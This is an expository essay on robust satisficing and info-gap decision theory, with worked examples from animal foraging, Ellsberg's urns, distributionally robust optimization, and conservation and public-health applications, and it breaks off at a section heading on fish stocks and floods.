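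Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, propose that these animals are robust satisficers. In their model, an animal has time T left and can stay in its patch, with an estimated yield of g₀ per minute, or pay an energy cost c to move to a patch with an estimated yield of g₁. Either estimate could be wrong by the same fraction h. For a need of r,

ĥ(stay) = 1 − r / (g₀T)

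ĥ(move) = 1 − (r + c) / (g₁T)

When moving has the higher predicted total, the curves cross at

r = cg₀ / (g₁ − g₀)

and an animal that needs less than this should stay.

For example, suppose an animal has 60 minutes left and estimates that its patch yields 10 joules per minute and the other patch yields 12. Moving uses 60 joules. The animal expects 600 joules if it stays and 660 if it moves, so an energy maximizer moves. The robustness curves cross at 300 joules, where the true yields are half the estimates and the better patch provides only 60 extra joules, the same amount that moving uses. An animal that needs 200 joules can survive larger errors than that, and with such errors staying provides more energy than moving, so staying is more robust.

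The formulas also predict when an animal should leave a patch that is running out of food. An energy maximizer leaves when the patch's estimated yield drops below 11 joules per minute. A robust satisficer that needs 200 joules waits until the yield falls to about 9.2, and one that needs 400 leaves at about 10.4. Hungrier animals should therefore behave more like energy maximizers. If an animal loses nothing by moving, it should leave at the same yield under both rules.

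Carmel and Ben-Haim found 26 studies that compared actual stays with the theorem's predictions. Animals stayed longer than predicted in 19 of them and about as long as predicted in four. The other three studies contradicted both models. The animals that overstayed included pigeons, blue jays, sunfish and parasitic wasps. Great tits stayed 20–50% too long in seven of twelve experiments, and some fruit flies stayed up to 25 times too long.

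The result is good evidence against simple energy maximization, but weaker evidence for robust satisficing. Ecologists already knew that animals overstay, and Ben-Haim writes that he and Carmel set out to explain it. Carmel and Ben-Haim tested only the direction of the error, because they had no way to measure how much energy each animal needed. They inferred from the good laboratory conditions and the absence of reported deaths that the animals usually needed little. But in some studies the experimenters kept animals at 80–90% of their original weight, and those animals may not have behaved as though they needed little.

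The count also depends on how one reads the studies. Twenty-four of the 26 came from an earlier review by the biologist Peter Nonacs, *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2001). The review reports that guinea pigs in one study matched the theorem in twelve trials and stayed too long in six, and that ruddy ducks came close to its predictions. Carmel and Ben-Haim count both studies in favour of robust satisficing. If neither counted, 17 of the 26 studies would still show overstaying, so the pattern doesn't depend on these two judgements.

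In his blog post, Ben-Haim infers from these results that satisficing must be advantageous, since evolution seems to have produced it. But the argument is circular if that advantage is also the reason for interpreting the results as satisficing. The argument needs separate evidence that the animals aren't overstaying for some other reason.

### Other reasons to stay

Nonacs explains overstaying without info-gap theory. He simulated animals that could starve or be eaten. For each combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and danger, he calculated which choice gave the best chance of long-term survival. In his main scenario, predators lie in wait in some patches. The longer an animal stays in a patch without meeting one, the safer the patch probably is, and moving exposes the animal to new danger.

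In these simulations, animals that maximized survival stayed in food patches longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. Animals that followed the theorem reached only 21% of the best strategy's survival score, but 98% when Nonacs made predation risk constant and removed the extra danger of travelling. Energy maximizers can therefore survive poorly, as Ben-Haim argues, but the best strategy here used known probabilities and set no requirement beyond staying alive.

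Risk-sensitive foraging theory also explains why animals might depart from energy maximization. In the 1980s, David Stephens formalized the energy budget rule. Suppose a bird can choose between a feeder that always gives 12 seeds and one that gives 6 or 18 with equal probability. Both average 12 seeds, so an energy maximizer has no reason to prefer either. But if the bird needs 10 seeds to survive the night, only the steady feeder guarantees survival, and if it needs 15, only the variable feeder gives it a chance.

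According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Caraco and colleagues found this pattern in yellow-eyed juncos, which preferred the steady feeder when well supplied with energy and the variable one when short of it. However, *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* says an extensive literature gives the pattern only weak support. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats spent less time in variable patches than in steady ones when travel between patches was short, but equal time when it was long. This fits the idea that animals tolerate more risk when food is harder to get, although the rats didn't come to prefer the variable patches.

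Bet-hedging works over generations instead of a single night. A lineage's growth compounds from year to year, so one terrible year can cancel several good ones. Suppose a bold type of animal triples its numbers in good years but shrinks to 0.4 of its size in bad years, while a cautious type grows by a factor of 1.3 in good years and 1.1 in bad ones. The bold type has the higher average factor, 1.7 compared with 1.2. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, it has multiplied about 6-fold and the cautious type about 36-fold. Selection therefore favours the cautious type for its higher long-run growth rate, even if no animal has a minimum it must reach.

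Some animals may stay too long by mistake. Adler (1999) models "blundering" foragers that can't time their departures exactly, and finds that in good enough environments they stay longer on average than an ideal forager would. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* instead explains long stays by assuming that extra food is worth less to an animal when food is plentiful. The paper relates this assumption to satisficing, but an animal that values food this way can still maximize expected value.

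### What would tell the explanations apart?

*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* points out that strategies with different aims can produce similar behaviour. This makes hunger, the obvious thing to vary, a weak test. Carmel and Ben-Haim's model predicts that animals overstay less when they need more, and one study in Nonacs's review found that blue jays overstayed more if they had eaten beforehand, which fits. But Nonacs's survival maximizers also behave more like energy maximizers when their reserves are low, as do animals that value extra food less when it is plentiful.

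Varying the danger from predators is a more informative test. If animals stay to avoid predators, they should overstay less when moving is no more dangerous than staying. Carmel and Ben-Haim's model predicts no change as long as travel still uses energy. They note that many laboratory animals overstayed even though they were generally free from predators. This somewhat supports their model, although caged animals may still behave as if a predator could be nearby.

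Robust satisficing can also be tested on animals that need more food than either option is predicted to provide. When the bird needs 15 seeds and both feeders average 12, both have zero robustness, so robust satisficing gives no reason to prefer one. A bird that maximizes its chance of survival takes the variable feeder, as the hungry juncos did. Ben-Haim could explain their choice by opportuneness, since the variable feeder can deliver more than 12 seeds. But he would then need a rule for when animals switch from robustness to opportuneness. The juncos could also learn how often each feeder delivered seeds, so their uncertainty may not have been severe.

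To test for bet-hedging, researchers could compare equally hungry animals from populations with different histories. Bet-hedging predicts more caution in populations where bad years have often hit all members at once, even if each animal's risk of starving that night is the same. Robust satisficing predicts no such difference if the animals have the same estimates and error scales.

The most direct test of Carmel and Ben-Haim's model would be to measure an animal's energy need, the energy it would lose in travel and the yields it has learned to expect, then predict when it will leave. Accurate predictions across several levels of energy need and travel loss would be much stronger evidence than a count of studies in which animals stayed too long.

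Researchers could also vary how much an animal has seen of the other patch. A robust satisficer should become more willing to move as it learns more. But an animal that combines past experience with new observations, as a Bayesian would, might do the same. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* points out that such an animal must somehow store and use probability distributions. If foragers do this, they may not face the kind of uncertainty Ben-Haim designed the theory for.

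### Could selection produce good info-gap models?

Ben-Haim's second premise, that greater robustness means a higher chance of survival, depends on a match between the info-gap model and the true distribution, which he calls coherence. An animal can't check this match, but Ben-Haim suggests that natural selection could favor coherent models, because animals with them would survive more often even if they were unaware of having a model. He adds that such models can be very simple, which would make them easier to evolve.

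This is possible, but selection acts on what animals do. A bird that stays for 24 minutes is equally safe whether it chose this through an info-gap model, a rough estimate of the odds or a fixed habit. The survival of long-staying birds therefore doesn't show that they have info-gap models. Selection also requires conditions that recur over many generations, and an inherited habit can come to reflect how often those conditions occur. When an environment changes in a way that no ancestor experienced, past selection doesn't ensure that the model is still coherent.

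Erring toward optimism can also work better than erring toward caution. Nonacs describes work by Bernard Roitberg on female fruit flies that overestimated or underestimated how quickly they could find new patches. With small or moderate errors, both kinds did almost as well as possible. With larger errors, the pessimists did worse than the optimists, and Roitberg found that optimistic behaviour was more common in wild flies. A robust satisficer gives up predicted gains to protect itself against bad errors, though it isn't necessarily pessimistic about its estimates.

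Carmel and Ben-Haim also draw on Darwin to argue that evolution preserves the fitter over the less fit, so an organism only has to beat its competitors, not be the best possible. This is true, but how well it must do then depends on its competitors. If a rival appears that survives equally well and raises more young, an animal that was previously good enough may no longer be. Competition can therefore keep raising the requirement, though not necessarily to the best possible performance.

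Testing these ideas would require a model in which animals inherit foraging rules, the rules vary, and their numbers change over generations. Ben-Haim's paper on the proxy theorems contains no such model, and he writes that it "does not deal with evolutionary processes per se". The paper supports the narrower claim that, under certain conditions, a more robust choice gives an individual a better chance of meeting its need.

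There is also little direct evidence here that differences in foraging lead to differences in survival. *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees* found that some birds consistently fed more than others and returned to food sooner after signs of a predator, but neither trait was associated with annual survival. Consistent differences in foraging therefore don't always produce a detectable difference in survival. The study didn't test when birds leave a patch, so it isn't evidence against Carmel and Ben-Haim's model.

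### Ellsberg's urns

Ben-Haim also uses robust satisficing to explain a well-known pattern in human choices. In a version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment, one urn contains 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People win $1,000 if they draw a black ball, and most choose the known urn. When the prize is for a white ball instead, most still choose the known urn. This is a paradox for expected-value theory. Preferring the known urn for black suggests that they expect fewer than 51 black balls in the other urn, and hence more than 49 white ones, so they should switch urns when white wins.

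Suppose someone guesses that the unknown urn is half white and treats the chance of winning as the reward. When white wins, the known urn guarantees a chance of 0.49, so it has unlimited robustness for any requirement up to that level. The unknown urn has a predicted chance of 0.50, but it is sure to meet a requirement of 0.45 only if the guess is off by no more than 10%. It is more robust than the known urn only for requirements between 0.49 and 0.50. When black wins, the known urn is better at every requirement. A robust satisficer will therefore usually choose the known urn both times.

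Ben-Haim accepts that other explanations, including maximin, fit the same choices. If someone thinks the unknown urn could contain anywhere from 40 to 60 white balls, its worst chance of winning is 0.40 for either colour, so maximin also favours the known urn both times.

Ben-Haim writes that in these experiments robust satisficers will reach their goals more often than people who optimize with their best model. The goal in his analysis is an acceptable chance of winning, rather than the prize itself. The known urn guarantees that chance, and the unknown urn may not. If the unknown urn is as likely to favour white as black, people who choose the known urn when white wins get the prize 49% of the time, compared with 50% for those who choose the unknown urn.

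## How does operations research build robust satisficing models?

Operations research, the applied mathematics of planning and logistics, has its own models of robust satisficing. In a prominent recent model, the decision maker minimizes fragility, the rate at which the shortfall from a target may grow as the true distribution moves away from a reference distribution. Minimizing fragility can favor a different crop from the one info-gap theory recommends, because fragility reflects how badly a crop fails as well as how soon. The model was developed as an alternative to distributionally robust optimization, in which the user sets a radius around the reference distribution instead of a target.

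### Setting a radius

In distributionally robust optimization, an analyst starts from a reference distribution P̂, usually the past records with equal weight on each. A firm that plans week by week and has one year of data has at most 52 records, so the true distribution may look quite different. The analyst therefore considers every distribution P within a chosen distance h of P̂ and picks the option whose worst expected reward is best:

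max over q of ( min of E_P[R(q, u)] over all P within distance h of P̂ )

This is the Γ-maximin rule that Troffaes and Gosling compared with info-gap theory, applied to one particular set of distributions.

The usual measure of distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose crop B yielded 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 tonnes per hectare in five past seasons. Changing the 8 to a 3 moves a fifth of the probability by 5 tonnes, so the new distribution is 1 tonne away from the old one, and the average falls from 8 tonnes to 7. No distribution within that distance has a lower average, so crop B's worst expected yield at a radius of 1 is 7 tonnes per hectare.

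The radius is hard to choose. If it is too small, the true distribution may lie outside it, and if it is too large, the guarantee may be too low to be useful. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2022) cites a theorem that limits the probability of the true distribution lying outside a given radius. But the constants in the theorem are hard to estimate, so analysts usually try several radii and keep the one that performs best on held-back data. A firm with few records can't do this reliably.

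### Setting a target

Another line of work starts from a target. In 1963 Abraham Charnes and William Cooper proposed the P-model, in which a planner maximizes the probability of meeting the requirements. In *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* (2009), David Brown and Melvyn Sim defined a broader class of "satisficing measures", which score a financial position by its ability to reach a goal. They argue that investors often find it much more natural to state a goal than a tolerance for risk. Some of these measures reward diversification, which the probability of success doesn't always do.

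Jaillet, Jena and colleagues (2022), in *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, built a general framework that includes both the P-model and robust optimization as special cases. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the robust optimization case, in which the planner fixes a target and looks for the largest uncertainty set for which a plan still reaches it. An info-gap analyst does the same to find the most robust option.

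Long and colleagues cite Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso for the idea of robust satisficing, but they don't look for the largest safe set. Their model chooses the option q with the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

r − E_P[R(q, u)] ≤ k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P

where r is the target and d is the distance between distributions. The smallest k that works for an option is its fragility. If k is 2 and the true distribution is half a unit away from P̂, the expected reward can be at most 1 below the target.

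When P equals P̂, the distance is zero, so an option has to reach the target on average under the reference distribution. If it doesn't, its fragility is infinite. An option that reaches the target in every possible case has a fragility of zero. Doubling every gap between reward and target doubles the fragility. If two plans have separate targets, the fragility of the combined plan for the combined target is at most the sum of their individual fragilities.

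Long and colleagues stress that their model is not just a looser form of distributionally robust optimization. A plan that guarantees the target within a radius of the reference distribution may fall short by any amount outside it. Their model accepts small shortfalls close to the reference distribution in exchange for a limit on shortfalls at every distance.

They also prove a statistical guarantee that holds when the past records are independent draws from the true distribution. For any fixed distance d, the probability that the true expected reward is more than k × d below the target shrinks exponentially as the number of records grows. The user doesn't have to choose d, because a smaller k gives a tighter limit at every distance.

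### The crops under both rules

Take the forecasts for crops A and B, 10 and 8 tonnes, as the averages of their reference distributions, and measure distance in steps of each crop's error scale, 3 tonnes for A and 1 tonne for B. The worst expected yields at distance h are then 10 − 3h and 8 − h, the same formulas as in the info-gap analysis. For a target of 7.5 tonnes:

| Distance h | Worst shortfall of crop A | Worst shortfall of crop B | A's shortfall per step | B's shortfall per step |
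|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.17 | 0.83 |

Crop A has a robustness of 0.83 and crop B has 0.5, so a robust satisficer in Ben-Haim's sense plants A. But beyond a distance of 1, A falls further short than B. If h can grow without bound, the shortfall per step approaches 3 for A and 1 for B. These are their fragilities, so Long and colleagues' model selects B. (The formulas eventually give negative yields. If yields stop at zero, the fragilities are 2.25 and 0.94, and B is still the choice.)

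If errors are unlimited, each crop's fragility equals its error scale for any target at or below its forecast. The model therefore selects B for targets up to 8 tonnes and A for targets from 8 to 10 tonnes. Info-gap theory switches from B to A at 7 tonnes, so the two rules give different choices only for targets between 7 and 8 tonnes.

In that range, as in the earlier comparison with maximin, A is better if the grower would lose her farm after any shortfall, and B may be better if the harm grows with each missing tonne.

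When the reward is only pass or fail, minimizing fragility is the same as maximizing robustness. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, the target is 1, and the reference distribution puts all its probability on the estimate. The nearest failure is at distance ĥ and falls short of the target by 1. More distant failures fall short by no more than that, so the fragility is 1/ĥ, which is smallest when the robustness ĥ is largest.

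Fragility corrects one of the two faults shown earlier with crops E and F, where a small rise in F's forecast was enough to make a robust satisficer choose F despite its much larger shortfalls. E has a fragility of 0.1 and F has a fragility of 5, so the model keeps E. But the grower still gives up F's far higher average yield, because the model gives no credit for expected yields above the target.

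### Solving the model

The definition covers infinitely many distributions, but with the Wasserstein distance a computer can check each past record separately. Imagine an opponent who may alter every record but has to pay the decision maker k for each unit of change. An option's fragility is at most k if its average reward, including these payments, is still at least r:

average over records s of ( min over u of [ R(q, u) + k × |u − u_s| ] ) ≥ r

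where u_s is the value in record s. Distributionally robust optimization uses the same average. The analyst subtracts k × h from it and chooses q and k to make the result as large as possible. The two models are therefore similar to solve, and for many common problems both become linear programs, which computers can solve quickly even when they are large.

For some problems with yes-or-no decisions, the satisficing model needs much less computation than distributionally robust optimization. Long and colleagues consider a shortest-path problem with 1,000 road segments and a maximum delay of 10 on any segment. Their method for distributionally robust optimization requires solving 1,001 ordinary shortest-path problems, while the satisficing model requires solving 20. The planner finds the smallest k to within 0.00001 by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

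Problems with a second stage, such as moving stock between shops after demand becomes known, are generally too hard to solve exactly. Long and colleagues approximate them by making each second-stage decision a linear function of demand and of demand's distance from a past record. If the second stage can always make up for a bad first decision, for instance through emergency orders, the approximation has a solution for every target achievable on the past data.

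### Two simulations

Long and colleagues tested the model on a simulated portfolio of ten stocks, with a limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. They used 30 past returns to choose portfolios and evaluated them on 10,000 new ones. Maximizing the average past return produced a portfolio that lost an average of 25% of the capital in the worst 5% of new cases, although the limit was 10%. The satisficing portfolios often had smaller average losses in the worst 5% of cases than distributionally robust portfolios with the same average return. With 300 past returns and the same limit, the two methods did about equally well.

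In this problem, minimizing fragility means making the largest holding as small as the target and the loss limit allow. The distance adds up the errors in all ten returns, so a given total error reduces the portfolio's return most when it all falls on the largest holding. If that holding is 30% of the portfolio, each percentage point by which its return falls short lowers the portfolio's return by 0.3 points. A modest target therefore leads to equal shares, a simple rule that many more elaborate models have failed to beat consistently. But the distance counts a one-point error the same for every stock, even though some of the simulated stocks are much more volatile than others, so the choice of error scale matters here as it does in info-gap theory.

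The second simulation involved 20 shops that could order stock in advance for 10 per unit or in an emergency for 30. The planner had only five past records of demand. Among plans that spent the same amount on advance orders, the satisficing ones had lower costs than the distributionally robust ones on average and at the 90th and 95th percentiles.

Long and colleagues then raised the largest possible demand at each shop from 40 to more than 200. The range of radii that worked well changed considerably, while the range of good targets, as a percentage of the best cost on past data, stayed about the same. This supports their claim that a target is easier to set than a radius. However, the model's inventors ran these simulations themselves, and they say they haven't ruled out problems in which distributionally robust optimization performs better.

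### Do the two models give different answers?

Robust satisficing and robust optimization models often have the same solutions. Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, prove that, with the Wasserstein distance and a convex objective, each target has a matching radius for which the two models share an optimal solution. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove a similar result that also covers unknowns other than distributions, and conclude that satisficing models are, under mild convexity assumptions, "robust formulations in disguise". *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) finds the same correspondence for a seller who doesn't know the distribution of what buyers will pay.

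These theorems raise the question of why the models behaved differently in the simulations. Dividing the grower's land suggests an answer. Let x be the share planted with crop A, and suppose both crops' errors can reach h steps together. The worst expected yield is then

8 − h + 2x(1 − h)

Under distributionally robust optimization, the grower plants only A if the radius is below 1 and only B if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every division of the land guarantees the same 7 tonnes. Under the satisficing model, the grower plants A on a quarter of the land for a target of 8.5 tonnes and on half for a target of 9. Both divisions are also solutions at a radius of 1, but someone who tries different radii could easily miss them. In simulations by Long and colleagues, the results likewise sometimes jumped after a small change in the radius but changed smoothly with the target.

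If the grower has to plant the whole field with one crop, the satisficing model and distributionally robust optimization can select different crops. Suppose the grower can also choose crop G, which has a forecast of 9 tonnes and an error scale of 2.2. With a target of 8.5 tonnes, crop B's forecast is too low and G is less fragile than A, so the satisficing model selects G. Distributionally robust optimization never selects G, because at every radius either A or B has a higher worst-case expected yield. Info-gap theory never selects G either. An appendix by Wang and colleagues contains a similar case with three yes-or-no decisions.

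G is a sensible compromise for someone who can't divide the field. If she could, half A and half B would have the same forecast as G and a fragility of only 2. So the satisficing model does more than offer a convenient way to choose a radius, at least when the options are few and separate.

### Learning from data

In machine learning, the reference distribution is the training data, and the true distribution is whatever the system meets in use. Several groups have carried the satisficing model into this setting:

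- Sim et al. (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, combine it with predictions from side information, and report significant improvements over their benchmarks, particularly when data are scarce.
- *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) describes earlier experiments by Sim and colleagues on well-known data sets, in which satisficing generally beat robust optimization after both had their settings tuned on held-back data.
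- *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) extends the approach to deep neural networks.

Other researchers have applied robust satisficing to systems that learn by trial and error. In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023), Saday and colleagues adapted Bayesian optimization, a way of searching for good settings with few trials. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) reports that they proved an upper limit on the method's regret and that it outperformed a distributionally robust version in experiments. It also reports that satisficing did better than the usual robust method in work by Ruan and colleagues on Markov decision processes, a standard model of choices made in sequence.

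A more basic question is how well a decision learned in one environment will do in another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive limits on the reward lost. For the satisficing model, the part of the limit that the user can influence is

k × (distance between the two environments) + tolerance

where the tolerance is how far the target lies below the best average reward on the training data. A larger tolerance lowers k, so the user gives up some reward at home for less sensitivity to change. For distributionally robust optimization, the corresponding part is L times the distance by which the new environment lies outside the radius, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. L is the most that any option's reward can change per unit of distance, and k is never larger than L.

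In one of their examples, a learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of −|1 − xu|. In the training data u is always 1, so the best choice there is x = 1, with a reward of 0. Distributionally robust optimization also gives x = 1 for any radius below 1, while the satisficing model with a tolerance of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. The satisficing choice earns −0.6 whether u stays at 1 or turns out to be 4, while the distributionally robust choice earns 0 in the first case and −3 in the second. The satisficing choice does better only if u is above about 1.43 or below zero, so it does worse than the distributionally robust choice after most small changes in the environment.

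Li and colleagues then compare how well the two models use partial knowledge. Distributionally robust optimization has the better limit if the user knows how far the environment will move but not in which direction, because the user can set the radius to that distance. Satisficing has the better limit if the user knows the direction but badly underestimates the distance. It is enough for the assumed distance to be at most 1 − k/L times the true distance, which is half the true distance when k is half of L. If the user guesses the distance correctly or too high, neither model has a clear advantage.

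In a stocking problem with rising demand, satisficing cost less when advance orders were cheap and the planner had greatly underestimated the rise. This advantage shrank as advance orders became more expensive, and it reversed when the planner had overestimated the rise. The theoretical results compare upper limits, so they don't show which model will do better in a particular case. They give some support to satisficing when nobody knows how wrong the reference distribution is, the situation Ben-Haim has in mind, but only if someone knows the direction of the error.

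### Old objections and new ones

The fragility model partly answers the criticism that info-gap analysis is local, because it limits the shortfall at every distance from the estimate. This answer doesn't work when rewards are pass or fail. In the earlier rainfall example, variety C could tolerate an error of 100 millimetres and variety D only 50, so their fragilities are 1/100 and 1/50. The model selects C, as info-gap theory does, even though D succeeds over a much wider range.

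The model also depends on a good reference distribution, and in one respect more heavily than info-gap theory does. With a target of 7.5 tonnes, it selects crop B as long as B's forecast is at least 7.5. If the agronomist lowers that forecast from 7.5 to 7.4, B's fragility jumps from 1 to infinity and the grower switches to A. B's info-gap robustness, by contrast, would be zero at both forecasts. A grower with no past yields for a new crop has no data for a reference distribution, so she is back to relying on a single guess.

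Because the model counts distant possibilities, its results also depend on the outer limit of the uncertainty, which an info-gap analyst can usually ignore. If neither forecast could be wrong by more than 0.9 steps, the fragilities at a target of 7.5 would be 0.22 for A and 0.44 for B, and A would be the choice. With no outer limit, the model can give two options the same fragility even when one is clearly better. If both crops had an error scale of 1 tonne, both would have a fragility of 1 at any target up to 8, although A's worst expected yield would be 2 tonnes higher than B's at every distance.

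Some problems have no solution unless the possible error is limited. Kurtz and van Parys describe a company placing a service hub, where customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. If customers could be arbitrarily far away, the cost can grow faster than any fixed multiple of the error, so every location has infinite fragility. The model works only when the lowest achievable worst-case cost grows no faster than in proportion to the error.

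Kurtz and van Parys also object that the guarantee depends on an arbitrary target, a criticism also made of info-gap theory. They propose comparing each plan's guarantee with the best one available at every distance, and choosing the plan whose largest gap is smallest. If the grower can divide her land and the forecasts may be wrong by up to three steps, she minimizes the largest gap by planting a third of the land with A. Her worst expected yield is then never more than 1.33 tonnes below the best available. This method needs no target, but she has to say how large the errors could be.

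Finally, a limit on the expected shortfall still allows a very bad season if good ones offset it. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) instead limits the actual shortfall, in proportion to how far the outcome is from the prediction. This is more useful to a hungry household, because a good long-run average won't feed it through a failed harvest.

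## What has info-gap analysis achieved in practice?

Researchers have applied info-gap theory to endangered animals, fisheries, epidemics, floods, polluted groundwater and electricity supply. Some studies show only that an analyst can carry out the calculation for a realistic problem. In others, the analysis led to different advice than the best estimates alone would have given. Neither result shows that people who followed the advice did better, because that would require evidence of what happened after the decision.

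### A reversal in rhino conservation

By the mid-1980s, only a few small subpopulations of the Sumatran rhino remained in Southeast Asia. In 1987 Maguire and colleagues used a decision tree to compare ways of saving the species, and captive breeding had the highest expected value. Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, reanalysed a simplified version of the problem. They considered four possible causes of decline and estimated the chance that a population would survive for 30 years under each option:

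| Cause of decline | Probability | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Loss of habitat | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Demographic accidents | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Disease | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Expected chance of survival | | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.195 |

Demographic accidents are chance events, such as several deaths in one bad year, that can wipe out a small population. Captive breeding has the best expected result, although it offers almost no protection against these accidents, which are the most likely of the four threats. Regan and colleagues chose the figures for illustration and assumed that only one threat operates at a time, though they noted that the rhino probably faces all four together.

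Their info-gap model lets every probability and every survival chance be wrong by up to a fraction h, as long as the probabilities of the four threats still add up to 1. In the worst case, all the survival chances fall by that fraction and demographic accidents become more likely, because every option does worst against them. The worst expected chances of survival are then

captive breeding: (1 − h)(0.195 − 0.185h)

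new reserve: (1 − h)(0.14 − 0.05h)

Regan and colleagues report that the reserve overtakes captive breeding at a horizon of about 0.15. They recommend captive breeding to a manager who requires an expected survival chance of 0.12, and the reserve to one who would accept 0.07. Their table and info-gap model do produce a reversal, but not until a horizon of about 0.41, where both options have a worst expected chance of 0.071:

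| Required chance of survival | Robustness of captive breeding | Robustness of new reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.07 | 0.411 | 0.413 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

At a requirement of 0.07, the two options are nearly tied. The reserve is clearly ahead only for a manager who would accept about a 95% chance of losing the population. A manager with a higher goal would get the same advice from info-gap theory as from expected value.

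### Targets for tuberculosis

HIV makes tuberculosis (TB) harder to predict because it changes who falls ill, how quickly and how often the disease returns. In *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence*, Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola (2012) examined what health officials can promise when their model of the epidemic may be wrong. The model divides people into groups, such as uninfected, untreated, treated and recovered, and moves them between groups at estimated rates. Seven of these rates are uncertain, including the infection rates for TB and HIV and the rates at which recovered patients relapse. Each has its own error scale, typically half the width of an interval estimate.

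The requirement is a ceiling on the number of TB cases after a set number of years, as a percentage of the initial population. In the main example, cases start at 4.2% and the model predicts 2.1% after ten years. The prediction keeps improving after that, but errors in the rates also have longer to build up. The robustness of the same treatment programme therefore depends on both the ceiling and the target date:

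| Ceiling on TB cases | Robustness at 10 years | Robustness at 20 years | Robustness at 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 3.7% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

A ceiling of 2% is most robust with a target date of 30 years, and a ceiling of 3.7% is most robust with a target date of 10 years. This preference reversal is between target dates, not treatments. Officials who run the programme for 30 years will pass through all three dates, so they can use the table to judge which promise is safer to make, but not to decide what to do.

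Even the best of these promises at 2% is fragile. Its robustness of 0.12 allows each rate to be wrong by up to 12% of its error scale, and most of the scales are about half the estimated rate. The promise therefore withstands an error of only about 6% in the TB infection rate among people without HIV. It withstands a 32% error in the HIV infection rate, which has a much wider error scale.

When Ben-Haim and colleagues compare actual programmes, robustness and the best estimates mostly favour the same ones. In their main example, diagnosing and curing more active cases leads to more TB after ten years, because more people recover and can then relapse. It also lowers robustness. Adding measures that halve the faster relapse rates improves both the prediction and the robustness. In another comparison, two programmes have nearly the same robustness curve, so officials could choose the cheaper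 or simpler one. That advice is useful, but comparing predictions would probably have led to it too.

The study also shows how much the ranking of programmes can depend on what the requirement leaves out. In the model, reducing HIV infections raises the number of TB cases and lowers robustness, because people who would have died of HIV survive and some of them relapse. An official who ranked programmes only by robustness to the TB ceiling would prefer the one that let more people catch HIV. Ben-Haim and colleagues don't recommend this, and say that HIV control needs compensating measures against TB. But their requirement counts only TB cases, and greater robustness can't correct for its omission of deaths.

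### How much contaminated soil to remove

At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, a spill left a contaminant in the soil above an aquifer that supplies a town with water. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* presents a scenario representative of this site, in which a decision maker must choose what fraction q of the contaminant to remove. By law, the concentration at a monitoring point near the spill must never exceed the regulatory limit.

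The main unknown is how fast the contaminant will reach the aquifer. Rain and melting snow carry it down, and past weather is a poor guide to future extremes. The nominal estimate is a curve of the expected contaminant flow over time. The info-gap model is energy-bound, meaning that it limits the total squared error relative to the total square of the curve, so it allows both one very large surge and a series of smaller ones.

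Write L for the legal limit, C for the predicted concentration at the monitoring point at time t, and S for the most that one unit of h can add to it. Then

ĥ(q) = the smallest value of (L − C) / S at any time t

The numerator is the margin that the prediction leaves below the limit. To find S, the analyst looks for the error in the flow that does the most damage. The worst error concentrates the extra contaminant at the times from which it will reach the monitoring point together. An inequality due to Schwarz gives its size without a search through all possible curves:

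S = √( total squared nominal flow × total squared response )

Both totals run up to time t, and the response is the concentration at the monitoring point that follows a single pulse of contaminant.

Suppose the flow shrinks in proportion to the amount removed. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the predicted concentration at the most dangerous moment is 80% of the legal limit without any removal, and that one unit of h could add another 160%.

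| Contaminant removed | Predicted concentration (% of limit) | Added by one unit of h (% of limit) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 160 | 0.125 |
| Half | 40 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Three quarters | 20 | 40 | 2 |

The site already complies according to the best estimate, so a manager who trusted it would have no legal reason to remove any soil. But that decision has a robustness of only 0.125, so it could withstand little error. However, removing more soil always lowers the predicted concentration and raises the robustness, so the two measures rank the options identically. Maximizing robustness alone would mean removing all the soil.

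Digging is expensive, though, and can expose workers to the contaminant or spread it elsewhere. The requirement doesn't account for these drawbacks, so the manager has to decide how much protection is worth them. The calculation helps by showing how much robustness each further stage of digging adds.

### Fish stocks, floods and larger models

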